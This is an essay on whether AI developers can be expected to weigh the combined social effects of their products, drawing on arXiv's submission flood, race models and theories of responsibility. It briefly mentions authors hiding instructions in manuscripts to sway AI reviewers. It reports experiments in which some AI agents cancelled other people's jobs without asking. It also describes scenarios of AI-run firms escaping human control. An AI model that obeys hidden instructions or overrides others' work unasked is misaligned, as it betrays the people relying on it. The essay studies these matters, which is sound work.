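# Whether AI Companies Can Be Expected to Consider the Cumulative Social Effects of Their Products

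## What it means to consider where AI products lead

The cumulative social effects of AI are the changes that many AI products together make to work, learning, public debate and private life over years. Developers build AI models, and the few that build the most capable ones are called frontier developers. Deployers, such as employers, schools and hospitals, put AI products to use. Both make deployment decisions, as when a developer releases a model or feature or a hospital installs one. The combined effect of these products and decisions on society is called the cumulative path, and critics complain that nobody examines it. The dispute over whether companies can be expected to examine it is partly about facts, such as what firms look at and what anyone could know in time, and partly about duty.

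### The flood of papers at arXiv

Scientific publishing offers a case small enough to trace from start to finish. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators, who are experts in their fields, check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards. Writing for the archive in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reported 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also brought almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

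Each author had a good reason to write more, since publishing helps researchers win jobs and grants. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to detect AI-assisted abstracts among 2.1 million preprints, then compared authors who had adopted AI tools with similar authors who had not. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv and by more on two other archives. The largest gains, up to 89.3%, went to scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably find it hard to write in English. So the extra papers are not all waste, and some come from people the old system held back.

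The people who check papers had no matching gain, and they lost the shortcut of treating complex prose as a sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with better odds of publication in papers written without AI, but with worse odds in AI-assisted papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 230 publications and institutional records, describes the general problem as a capacity imbalance, in which producing and revising a paper with AI takes little effort but establishing whether it is sound still takes a lot of work.

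From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris called the cap a stopgap. In a statement that Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors took up too much of the moderators' time, which could delay good papers by days or weeks. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though the total might have been even higher without the cap.

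An analysis by Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, suggests that a limit per person would miss most of the growth in papers. Between September 2025 and September 2026, mathematics papers without a computer science listing rose from 3,945 to 8,203. Contaldi attributes 67% of that growth to a larger number of distinct authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. Most of the new volume therefore came from people posting one or two papers each, whom the cap does not affect. This doesn't quite refute Dietterich, because a few authors may still take up the moderators' time with bad papers, and Contaldi's counts don't measure quality.

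The timing of the increase is more directly relevant to AI companies. Contaldi dates the break in the overall trend to between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after developers released several models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Until then, submissions outside computer science had grown at about 8% a year, close to the historical rate, even though chatbots had been available for three years. This does not fit easily with the large gains for early adopters. Contaldi also cites a criticism of how Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption, which is that an author who posts several papers in a month gives the detector more chances to flag one. The evidence linking the increase to the new models is its timing and its pattern across fields, with the biggest rises where researchers can do all their work at a desk. Some other change in early 2026 could have produced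 the same pattern, though Contaldi knows of no candidate. Contaldi's own paper is an example of the trend. An AI agent retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours, work that Contaldi estimated would take at least a week by conventional means.

If that attribution is right, a few release decisions roughly doubled the load on volunteer mathematicians who don't work for any AI company. It seems unlikely that any developer or author wanted this outcome.

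### Kahn's tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general pattern in 1966, using a railway as his example. In the 1950s the train was the only dependable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. Fares no longer brought in enough to keep the service going, and the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay, as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts.

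Kahn's explanation is that the travellers and the railway made decisions that differed in size and timescale. Each traveller decided about one trip. No single trip could close the railway, so a traveller choosing the bus had little reason to consider the line's survival. The railway made one large, nearly all-or-nothing decision based on the sum of those trips. Every bus ticket therefore added slightly to the case for closing the line, though travellers were never asked whether they wanted it closed. Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". If a hundred customers each choose an option, and the market responds by making it the only one, they wouldn't necessarily have voted for that result.

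Kahn also proposed asking each resident how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges exceeded what people spent on fares, then fares didn't reflect everything the line was worth to them. Kahn judged by introspection that the pledges would have been higher. Nobody ran the survey, and people pledge more easily than they pay, so Ithaca is better evidence of how such a market failure can happen than of its size. The ecologist William Odum later applied the idea to things that have no ticket price, such as the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of them disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate conversions, without anyone deciding to destroy half the marshes.

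Scientists who individually choose data-rich topics may together be narrowing the range of topics that science studies. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% shrinkage in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively. The difference in publication rates partly reflects which scientists adopt AI, and the shrinkage in topics is small.

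Kahn observed that a business, unlike its customers, has to add up many purchases in advance to plan. This applies especially well to AI companies. A developer that forecasts demand for a research assistant is already thinking about millions of small choices at once, but its forecast covers only sales and leaves out how those choices affect moderators or anyone else who isn't buying.

### Two senses of "expected"

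"You can't expect a company to think about that" may be a prediction about what companies will do or an excuse based on what they owe. The evidence for the prediction is what companies publish, what they study and what they gain by it, while the evidence about what they owe consists largely of arguments about responsibility. Someone could confidently predict that no developer will study the workload of journal referees before its next release, and still believe that developers should.

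The two senses constrain each other. A company can't have a duty to make a forecast that nobody could make, so the duty covers only effects that someone could foresee. If a regulator enforces that duty, the prediction of what companies will do also changes.

"Consider" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a company investigates a cumulative effect, gives it some weight in a decision, or decides differently because of it. A firm could commission an excellent study of AI and scientific publishing, read it carefully, and still release the model on the planned date. Whether that firm has considered the effect depends on which of these the speaker was asking for.

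### One release, one company, one industry

A company can ask where its products lead at three scales, and at arXiv the answers differ.

A developer can test whether a new model invents references or fabricates data. A model that passes may still add to the flood of papers that moderators have to review, because sound papers take up their time too. No test of one model in isolation can detect this effect.

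Looking at a company's whole product line reveals other effects. The same firm may sell a chatbot that drafts a paper, an agent that runs the analysis and a tool that referees use to write their reports. Each product changes the demand for the others, and the firm is better placed than any outsider to study their combined effects.

No single firm can see all the effects of the industry's products. If one company's model refuses to write a paper with little substance, the author can try a competitor's. Wang and colleagues describe a loop that involves many companies and institutions: AI increases the number of papers, reviewers use AI to keep up, some authors hide instructions in their manuscripts to sway the AI reviewers, and conferences introduce new rules. They consider the evidence for these steps fairly strong, but the evidence on how authors adapt to the new rules much weaker. The loop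 is already under way, and Contaldi cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at one major machine-learning conference in late 2025 without human help.

Much of the public argument confuses these scales. When a critic complains about the industry's effect on science and a company answers that its latest model passed its safety tests, both may be correct.

### Externalities, races and two kinds of harm

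An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decider. Pollution is the standard example, and it applies to AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI firms do not bear the full environmental cost of their operations. The public and later generations bear the rest.

In a race problem, companies would all prefer mutual restraint, but each loses by holding back alone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this problem among companies that deploy AI. In the model, firms in an industry can replace staff with AI. Workers who lose their pay buy less of what the industry sells, because new jobs or public transfers replace only part of their lost income. A firm that automates keeps all of its savings but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the rest falls on its rivals.

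As an invented example, suppose an industry has ten firms. Automation saves a firm 10 but costs the industry 20 in lost profit, spread evenly, so a firm that automates loses 2 and comes out 8 ahead, whatever the other nine do. If all ten automate, each saves 10 and loses 20, so each ends up 10 worse off than if none had automated. Even if every manager worked this out beforehand, each firm would still gain by automating, which is why the paper concludes that "foresight alone cannot prevent the race". This result comes from a model, and how strongly it applies to a real industry depends on how much income displaced workers recover. But it is relevant here because the companies in the model can consider the cumulative effect and still proceed.

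A race problem harms the companies that are racing, while an externality may harm only bystanders. When only bystanders are harmed, the companies have no common interest in stopping. The layoff model has both problems, since firms and workers both lose.

Harms also differ in how easily they can be traced. An investigator can tie an acute harm to one event and one system. The usual example is a cyberattack through a company's AI system. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that counts only its own losses from a breach when deciding how much AI to deploy. Because breaches usually hurt outsiders too, the firm deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society, and sometimes more.

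A diffuse harm consists of many small effects from many products, none of them serious alone. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) offers a theoretical example. Society's ability to check what AI produces depends on how many people keep up the relevant skills, and everyone benefits from that ability whether or not they contribute to it. A person who lets AI do the thinking takes into account their own small loss of practice, but not the small reduction in everyone else's protection. The model also includes a race, because people who abstain from AI compare badly with those who use it. Nobody has measured the size of this effect the way arXiv can count papers, and even if it were large, there would be no single incident to investigate.

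### Who decides, and what they look at

When executives at an AI developer decide what to build and when to release it, they normally consider what the model can do, what it costs to run and what rivals are about to launch. Frontier developers also test for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, under published rules called frontier safety frameworks. Even so, they may give these acute dangers too little weight. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a new model makes hacking easier, the costs fall mainly on victims, and that firms do not fully account for those costs when deciding on release.

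Investors decide which companies can afford to build the next model. They compare growth and expected returns, and they choose between firms far more often than between products. A deployer considers whether a tool will save money or improve its own service, and what happens to the organization if the tool fails. Individual users, such as researchers who post papers on arXiv, mostly focus on their immediate task. All of these people can do their jobs conscientiously without anyone having to consider where AI products lead cumulatively.

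### The views and the questions that divide them

One view is that competition prevents anyone from controlling the overall direction of AI. Some who hold this view fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI takes over their roles. Another view is that those who build AI have a duty to explain to the public where it leads, whatever their rivals do. A third is that companies should not choose society's path at all, because nobody gave them the authority.

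The disagreement depends a good deal on whether companies already examine cumulative effects, and on whether anyone can foresee such effects in time and trace them to particular products. If a company did find something alarming, its incentives might keep it from acting. Companies might agree on a common course, or they might be too tempted to break the agreement. Public rules, including laws that define "systemic risk" differently, might let a society deliberately choose where AI products lead.

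## The view that competition keeps anyone from steering the whole

On this view, one AI company can no more steer the cumulative effects of AI products than one Ithaca traveller could have saved the railway. The company may understand those effects well, but it controls only its own releases, and a competitor will sell whatever it holds back. Its executives' good intentions therefore make little difference to the overall outcome. Some who hold this view add that people could lose control of their own institutions.

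### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through small improvements in AI, without any AI system seizing power. It argues that these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because the institutions depend on people in less visible ways. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%. Someone who wants coffee can usually buy it because they have money, and they usually have money because somebody needs their work.

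Ordinary competition then weakens this dependence. Suppose AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most mental work. A firm that lets AI choose suppliers and investments can act faster than one whose managers approve every decision, so the slower firm loses business until it does the same or closes. Firms can also save money by replacing people with AI. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training, and they owe payroll taxes and safe working conditions only to people. People who expect AI to take over a task also stop learning to do it, which makes the takeover more likely.

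As wages shrink relative to the economy, what people want to buy has less effect on what firms produce. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than now, through shares or government payments, but they direct a shrinking part of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

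*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if governments taxed AI profits and paid the money to citizens, the burden would shift to the state, which has problems of its own. Rentier states, whose governments live off oil or similar income, tend to be less accountable to their citizens than states that rely on taxing them. A government that lived off AI profits might also become less accountable, since it would pay its citizens and no longer need their taxes. If AI also ran the police and army, the government would no longer need officers who might refuse an order.

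Kulveit and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why people might fail to notice the process and stop it. Voters could ask the state to restrain companies, but companies that have grown rich on automation can lobby the state and pay to shape public opinion. Each institution that might correct the others is under pressure to adopt AI itself. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, because AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and governments already compete over AI for economic and military advantage.

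The economic steps in this argument are fairly conventional, if AI can do most of the work. The step from lost wages to lost political control is more doubtful. People keep their votes when they lose their jobs, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though its government also went on taxing wages. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technology keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because mass unemployment or a political backlash could cut off the investment that pays for the progress. Kulveit and colleagues argue from mechanisms and historical analogies, and they suggest measurements that would help settle the matter, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

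### Harms with no single author

The earlier *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) focuses on who is responsible, and sorts society-wide harms from AI with a series of questions. The first is whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the case is called "diffusion of responsibility". If there is one, the next questions are whether it expected a large effect on society, foresaw a danger or intended harm.

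Critch and Russell's real example of diffusion of responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage. Their fictional example, the "production web", is a much slower failure. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Fully automated companies prefer to trade with one another because those deals close faster, and eventually companies in mining, construction, freight and robotics supply each other with everything they need. For years the public gets cheap, excellent products. By the time people agree that these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, the public relies on the companies for basic needs and can't safely shut them down.

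Critch and Russell ask about knowledge and intention only once there is a unified group, so five separate developers who know exactly what they are contributing to fall into the same category, "diffusion of responsibility," as five who have never thought about it. The category therefore describes how a harm arose, but it doesn't establish that the contributors are blameless.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, may spread responsibility even further. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine categories of conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system. Some are familiar from any large organisation, where so many teams share a decision that no one person is responsible for it. Others are new, as when one model trains another or an agent starts other agents to do parts of its job.

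### Why AI companies might race when drug companies don't

Drug companies also compete to be first, but they don't generally skip safety trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explained why AI might be different. In established industries, customers, courts and regulators penalize companies for much of the harm they cause. Askell and colleagues thought all three pressures were weaker in AI.

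Customers can't easily judge how risky a complex model is, so they can't reward a safer one by paying more for it. Courts would find it hard to hold any one company liable if people gradually stopped trusting what they read online, because many products would have contributed. Future generations can't sue or boycott today's companies. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge to set good rules, and a company that dislikes the rules can move to another country. Developers may not be able to measure the social impact of their systems, and may release something harmful out of overconfidence.

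With so little to hold them back, developers may start spending less on safety tests and studies of social impact. A developer that does this can release its model sooner, which improves its position and worsens everyone else's, so its rivals have a reason to cut too. They may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

This account depends on there being a real advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also assume that companies are motivated only by profit, which they consider a useful worst case but not a plausible description. They wrote when almost no regulation was aimed at AI, so that part of their argument is out of date, but it is still difficult to make one company pay for a harm that many products cause.

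### When an agreement would be enough

An invented example shows why it matters how much of a harm falls on the companies themselves. Suppose five developers contribute to the same social harm. Each developer that slows down to correct its part loses 6 and reduces the harm by 20.

First suppose that each developer bears 2 of every 20, so the five together bear 10 and outsiders bear the other 10. A developer that acts alone spends 6 to save itself 2, which leaves it 4 worse off. If all five act, each spends 6 and saves 10, which leaves it 4 better off. An agreement would solve this problem if the developers kept to it, but they might not. If one quietly drops out while the other four carry on, it saves 8 and spends nothing. The other four are still 2 better off than if nobody had acted, so they may well tolerate the cheating.

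Now suppose that each developer bears only 1 of every 20 in harm, so that outsiders bear 15. A developer that acts alone spends 6 to save 1. If all five act, each spends 6 to save 5 and still loses 1. They would therefore reject even a perfectly enforceable agreement. Yet society would gain 70 if all five acted, because the harm would fall by 100 at a total cost of 30. If the developers care only about their own costs, only an outside rule will get them to act.

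At these prices, a developer will act alone if it bears more than 30% of the harm it prevents. It needs an agreement if its share is between 6% and 30%, and an outside rule if its share is below 6%. Voluntary pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress that several people proposed in 2026, would therefore suit harms in the middle range. Harms that fall almost entirely on bystanders, like the extra work for arXiv's moderators, probably belong in the lowest range.

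Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier, and four of them correspond to numbers in the first version of the example. Cooperation is easier when companies gain a lot if all cooperate (4 each here), lose little if they cooperate and the others don't (4), gain little by cheating (another 4), and lose a lot if nobody cooperates (10 each). The fifth condition is trust, which doesn't help in the second version because the developers there have nothing to gain from one another's cooperation.

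### Employers that share a screening tool

Deployers can fall into similar traps. In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations rely on the same algorithm. People usually worry that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and it is better than the people it replaces.

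In another invented case, two employers each hire one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding applicant and many others who are equally good. The employers choose in random order. Each employer's own reviewer ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time. A screening tool ranks that applicant first 60% of the time and second another 12% of the time. The reviewers and the tool make their mistakes independently, but the tool gives the same list to every employer that buys it.

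If both employers use their own reviewers, the first to choose finds the outstanding applicant half the time. When it fails, the second has its own 50% chance, so together they succeed 75% of the time, or 37.5% each. If one employer switches to the tool and its rival doesn't, its chance rises to 45% and the rival's falls to 35%. The rival can then raise its chance to 36% by switching too. But because both now use the same list, they miss the outstanding applicant whenever the tool ranks that person third or lower. Together they succeed only 72% of the time, or 36% each, so both are worse off than when they started, even though each switch improved the chances of the employer that made it.

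Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always a more accurate tool, however good the human reviewers are, that both firms will adopt even though doing so leaves them worse off in total. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

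The losses in their own examples are small. With three firms and four applicants whose quality ranges from 0 to 1, the average hire is worth 0.551 when all the firms use the tool and 0.552 when they all use human evaluators. In another example the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of how rankings go wrong, sharing a tool makes no difference, and a tool that is much more accurate than people leaves everyone better off.

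Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since shown, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that firms choosing selfishly still get at least half the total quality that the best possible combination of choices would give them, however many firms and tools there are. Half is the worst case, so typical losses should be smaller. The result requires that a ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. If a tool is systematically biased against some applicants, the guarantee weakens, and with enough bias it disappears. The guarantee also covers only the quality of the hires for employers. An applicant whom the shared tool underrates may find no employer willing to reconsider them, and that loss isn't counted.

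### Employers that share customers

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, models how far firms will automate when they share the loss in sales that each firm's layoffs cause.

Suppose a task costs 1 in wages if a worker does it and 0.30 if AI does, so automating it saves 0.70. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of the lost income elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales for each task automated. If there are seven firms, the one that automates bears a seventh of this loss, or 0.05. The cost of integrating AI rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest.

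Each firm will automate until that cost reaches 0.65, which is its saving minus its own share of the lost sales. It therefore automates 65% of its tasks. If it counted the whole industry's lost sales, it would stop at 35%, and all seven firms would earn more. A monopolist would also choose 35%, because it would bear the whole loss itself. If four of the seven firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would cut back only to 50%, while the other three stayed at 65%.

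Better AI makes the problem worse in this model. If AI also produces more per task than a person does, each firm hopes to take customers from the others by automating further, but these gains cancel out when all the firms do it. A universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but it would not slow automation, because each firm would receive the extra spending whether it automated or not.

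The crucial assumption is that displaced workers don't fully recover their income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, the result would reverse, and firms would automate too little. The model also assumes at first that the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and the gap narrows if they do. The example's spending share of one half is high for any single industry, since people who work in software don't spend half their pay on software. The numbers make more sense if the "industry" is most of the economy, but then a typical firm's share of the lost sales is far smaller than a seventh. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present their result as a vulnerability rather than an account of what is already happening, because layoffs have not yet been large enough for the predicted fall in profits to show up.

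### AI agents that share a budget

There is also some experimental evidence, though it concerns AI agents, not companies. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 simulated scenarios in which several people drew on one limited resource, and compared having a single agent work for everyone with giving each person their own agent. The scenarios covered four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs.

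With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result for the researchers, while the separate agents achieved 30%, even though they could message one another. At a simulated clinic with a full calendar, the single agent booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked whoever lost their slot in 84.3% of cases, compared with 70.5% for separate agents. In group food orders and travel bookings, a single agent honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

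The separate agents failed in several ways. As the teams sharing a budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on some other models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, several times per run, yet runs with this interference usually had better overall results. Communication didn't reliably help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other and relied on shared patient notes.

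Much of this looks more like everyone assuming that someone else will deal with the problem than like a race. The remedies fit that reading. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, Claude teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. These agents had no profits to protect, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether rival companies would accept a coordinator. They do show that decisions can add up to a bad result even without much greed, and that the fix can take little effort when somebody has the authority to impose it. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no such authority where different people's agents run into each other.

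### Would shareholders and customers allow it?

A serious objection to this view is that companies answer to people. Shareholders can replace directors, and customers can buy elsewhere. If AI systems do what their owners want, they will warn them about a coming disaster. Governments have restricted companies over far smaller dangers than the ruin of farmland and drinking water. Continuing to look after people would also cost a very rich economy little, so a company that did so need not fall far behind.

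This objection seriously weakens the production web story. One can reply that each board would be satisfied with its own company, given what the others were doing. Every board might prefer a slower and more careful industry, yet still tell its AI managers to stop checking in, because doing so takes time and rivals have stopped. But this requires the boards to keep failing to reach a bargain when their own survival is at stake, and governments not to intervene. A handful of governments have authority over most of the companies that matter, which makes a bargain between them easier. The story therefore works only if people notice too late, or if governments have already lost the will or the ability to step in. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how that could happen in their argument about the state, and the case for catastrophe depends heavily on that argument.

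Smaller harms are harder for owners and customers to prevent. In the automation model, shareholders lose money because the whole industry automates too much, but the shareholders of any one firm would lose even more if that firm alone held back. An investor who owned all seven firms, by contrast, would want them to stop automating at 35%.

In the second version of the five-developer example, three-quarters of the harm falls on outsiders, who may be neither shareholders nor customers. At arXiv, the authors who use AI are satisfied customers, but the volunteer moderators are not customers. The two employers in the hiring example are customers, and the shared tool hurts them, but they would have trouble noticing. Each sees that the tool finds the best applicant more often than its own reviewer did, and neither can observe the 37.5% chance it used to have. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that such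 losses can persist at a low level, with no sudden failure to draw attention to them.

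## The view that those who build AI owe an account of where it leads

On this view, developers owe the public at least an honest account of the effects they expect, the effects they have already seen, and what they intend to do about them. Competition may keep a company from changing where AI products lead, but the company can still study the question and publish what it finds. Giving this account is much less of a burden than slowing down. A developer in the five-developer example lost 4 or 5 by slowing down alone, while a good study of its products' effects would probably cost very little compared with training a model. Many who hold this view also want companies to act on what they learn, which is a separate and harder demand.

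### What developers know, control and promise

Organisations that buy AI systems usually can't assess the models inside them. Dent (2018) argued in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* that this puts a burden on the people who can. Dent described how two researchers filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states to find out how American governments used predictive software. Only one jurisdiction could provide information about the algorithms and how they were developed.

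Chatbots have widened this gap. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see roughly how many people use it to write papers, screen job applicants or do homework, and how those numbers change after a release. The moderators at arXiv had to infer this from the papers they received. Usage data shows what people ask for but not what then happens to a referee or a rejected applicant, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may not even see the requests.

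Developers can also change what the product will do, what it costs or when it comes out. They profit from it, and it seems fair that those who profit from an activity should pay to find out how it affects other people.

Several AI companies have also made promises. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the idea behind the company was to reduce the risk from everyone's models, not just its own. A company with that aim can hardly say that the industry's combined effects are not its concern. Someone who agrees with the economist Milton Friedman that managers should serve a company's owners may reject the argument from profit, but owners who invested in a company with such a mission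 knew about the promise.

### Responsible innovation

A duty to "consider the effects" is too vague to check. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, broke it into four demands: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They designed the framework for Britain's public research funders but argued that it applies more widely.

Anticipation means systematically asking "what if?" while the answers can still affect decisions. It doesn't require a single correct forecast. A developer preparing an agent that can draft a paper in an afternoon would work through what happens to peer review if a million researchers use it, and what happens if three competitors release something similar around the same time.

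Reflexivity, or reflection, means that people examine their own assumptions and motives. Staff at the same developer might ask why they assume that more papers mean faster science, or whether the people who want to launch manage those who write the impact study.

Inclusion means bringing outsiders into the discussion early, especially the people who will be affected. The customers here are the authors, so talking to customers wouldn't be enough. The developer would also need to hear from moderators, journal editors and perhaps students, and let them influence which effects it studies.

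Responsiveness is the ability to change plans because of the answers. The developer might postpone the agent, limit how many manuscripts one account can produce, or pay for the archives' extra screening. If it can do none of these things, meeting the other three demands will have little effect beyond producing a document.

Stilgoe and his co-authors developed the framework partly through a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. The team planned a field trial that would have pumped water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre up. The trial itself was close to harmless, and people objected mainly to what it might lead to. The funders made the team satisfy an independent panel, which asked about future uses and public opinion as well as safety. According to the University of Exeter, the team chose not to carry out the trial and consulted the public more widely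 instead. A dispute over a patent application also troubled the project, so that decision can't be credited to the framework alone.

The case shows that experts can stop a project because of a distant effect that no safety test would detect. But these experts had a public funder that could withhold permission, and no rival was about to launch its own balloon. An AI company could satisfy the first three demands on its own, but competition matters most for responsiveness.

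### The problem of many hands

Even if an AI company owes an account, it may be unclear who in the company owes it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and machine operators all had some part in the overdoses, and no one person's mistake explained them.

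Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) later argued that we can go further than we usually do in holding individuals responsible. On the standard account, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Both excuses are narrower than they sound. Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who chose not to know or was negligent. An oil executive didn't have to foresee which crew would skip which procedure, only that strong incentives to finish quickly make such lapses likely. Similarly, a developer didn't have to foresee the queue at arXiv, only that if writing becomes much easier and checking doesn't, the people who check will struggle. Officials who claim compulsion by saying "I had no choice" usually did have options, but disliked them.

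It is also easier to assign responsibility when the outcome is described precisely. Thompson points out that nobody may have caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but particular people did fail to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, nobody caused "AI's effect on science", but somebody at each developer decided whether to ask the archives about their capacity before releasing a research agent.

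Thompson concedes that this method has limits, because after we have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the damage may still be far greater than the sum of their faults. Punishing the organisation as a whole doesn't fully solve this, since individuals still have to pay for and carry out the reforms. So Thompson proposes "design responsibility", in which an organisation, or a government on its behalf, names particular people in advance to watch for dangerous patterns and change the structures that produce them, or at least recommend changes. If those people don't do the job, everyone knows whom to blame. They need to be both independent and well informed, which can conflict because the best information tends to come from friendly insiders. An AI company's overseer would need access to the company's usage data without depending on its goodwill.

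### Does one contributor make a difference?

A developer might reply that its own contribution is too small to matter. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave a careful version of this argument in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), using the example of taking a car that burns a lot of fuel for a drive on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. Global warming will happen without the drive, and if nobody else burned fuel, one drive would not cause it. Sinnott-Armstrong examined many moral principles and found none that clearly condemned the drive. He still thought that governments ought to act and that individuals ought to press them to.

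A researcher who posts one extra paper is in much the same position as the Sunday driver, but a frontier developer isn't, because there are only a few frontier developers. In the five-developer example, each can remove a fifth of the harm. The argument applies to a developer only if its customers would switch to a competitor and carry on as before, which depends on what the competitor would do.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit rejected the underlying reasoning. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the current running through a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, yet all end up in agony. Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

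The torturers differ from AI companies in two important ways. They know what they are doing together, and torture does the victims no good, whereas AI writing tools help a lot of people, including scientists who find it hard to write in English. A release isn't wrong merely because it belongs to a set with some bad effects. But Parfit's argument does show that a company can't justify a release by pointing out how little it would do in isolation. The company has to consider the good and bad effects of the whole set. If Thompson is right about negligence, a company that has avoided looking at those effects can't plead ignorance either.

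Christopher Kutz offered a different basis for responsibility in *Complicity* (2000). Thousands of Allied airmen took part in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, and no one crew made much difference to the result. Kutz held that each airman was nevertheless accountable because he had intentionally taken part in something they did together. This reasoning fits the staff of a single AI company, who knowingly work on the same product, but applies poorly to rival companies, since they have no joint project and each would be pleased if the others stopped. Kutz treated pollution by unconnected drivers as a harder case than Dresden.

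Iris Marion Young began with cases like that of the rival companies, where people do harm by behaving normally. Her main example in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) was clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and brands may obey the law and wish the workers well, yet still keep the system going. Young thought they share a responsibility to change it together. In her view, how much each should do depends on their power over the system, their benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others. A frontier developer would have a large share by at least the first two measures.

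Young wanted this responsibility to be forward-looking, and she was reluctant to blame people for the past. In the book's foreword, Martha Nussbaum objected that people who ignore a responsibility for years eventually deserve blame. Nussbaum seems right. A developer that had no idea in 2023 what its tools would do to scientific archives has much less of an excuse after the autumn of 2026.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

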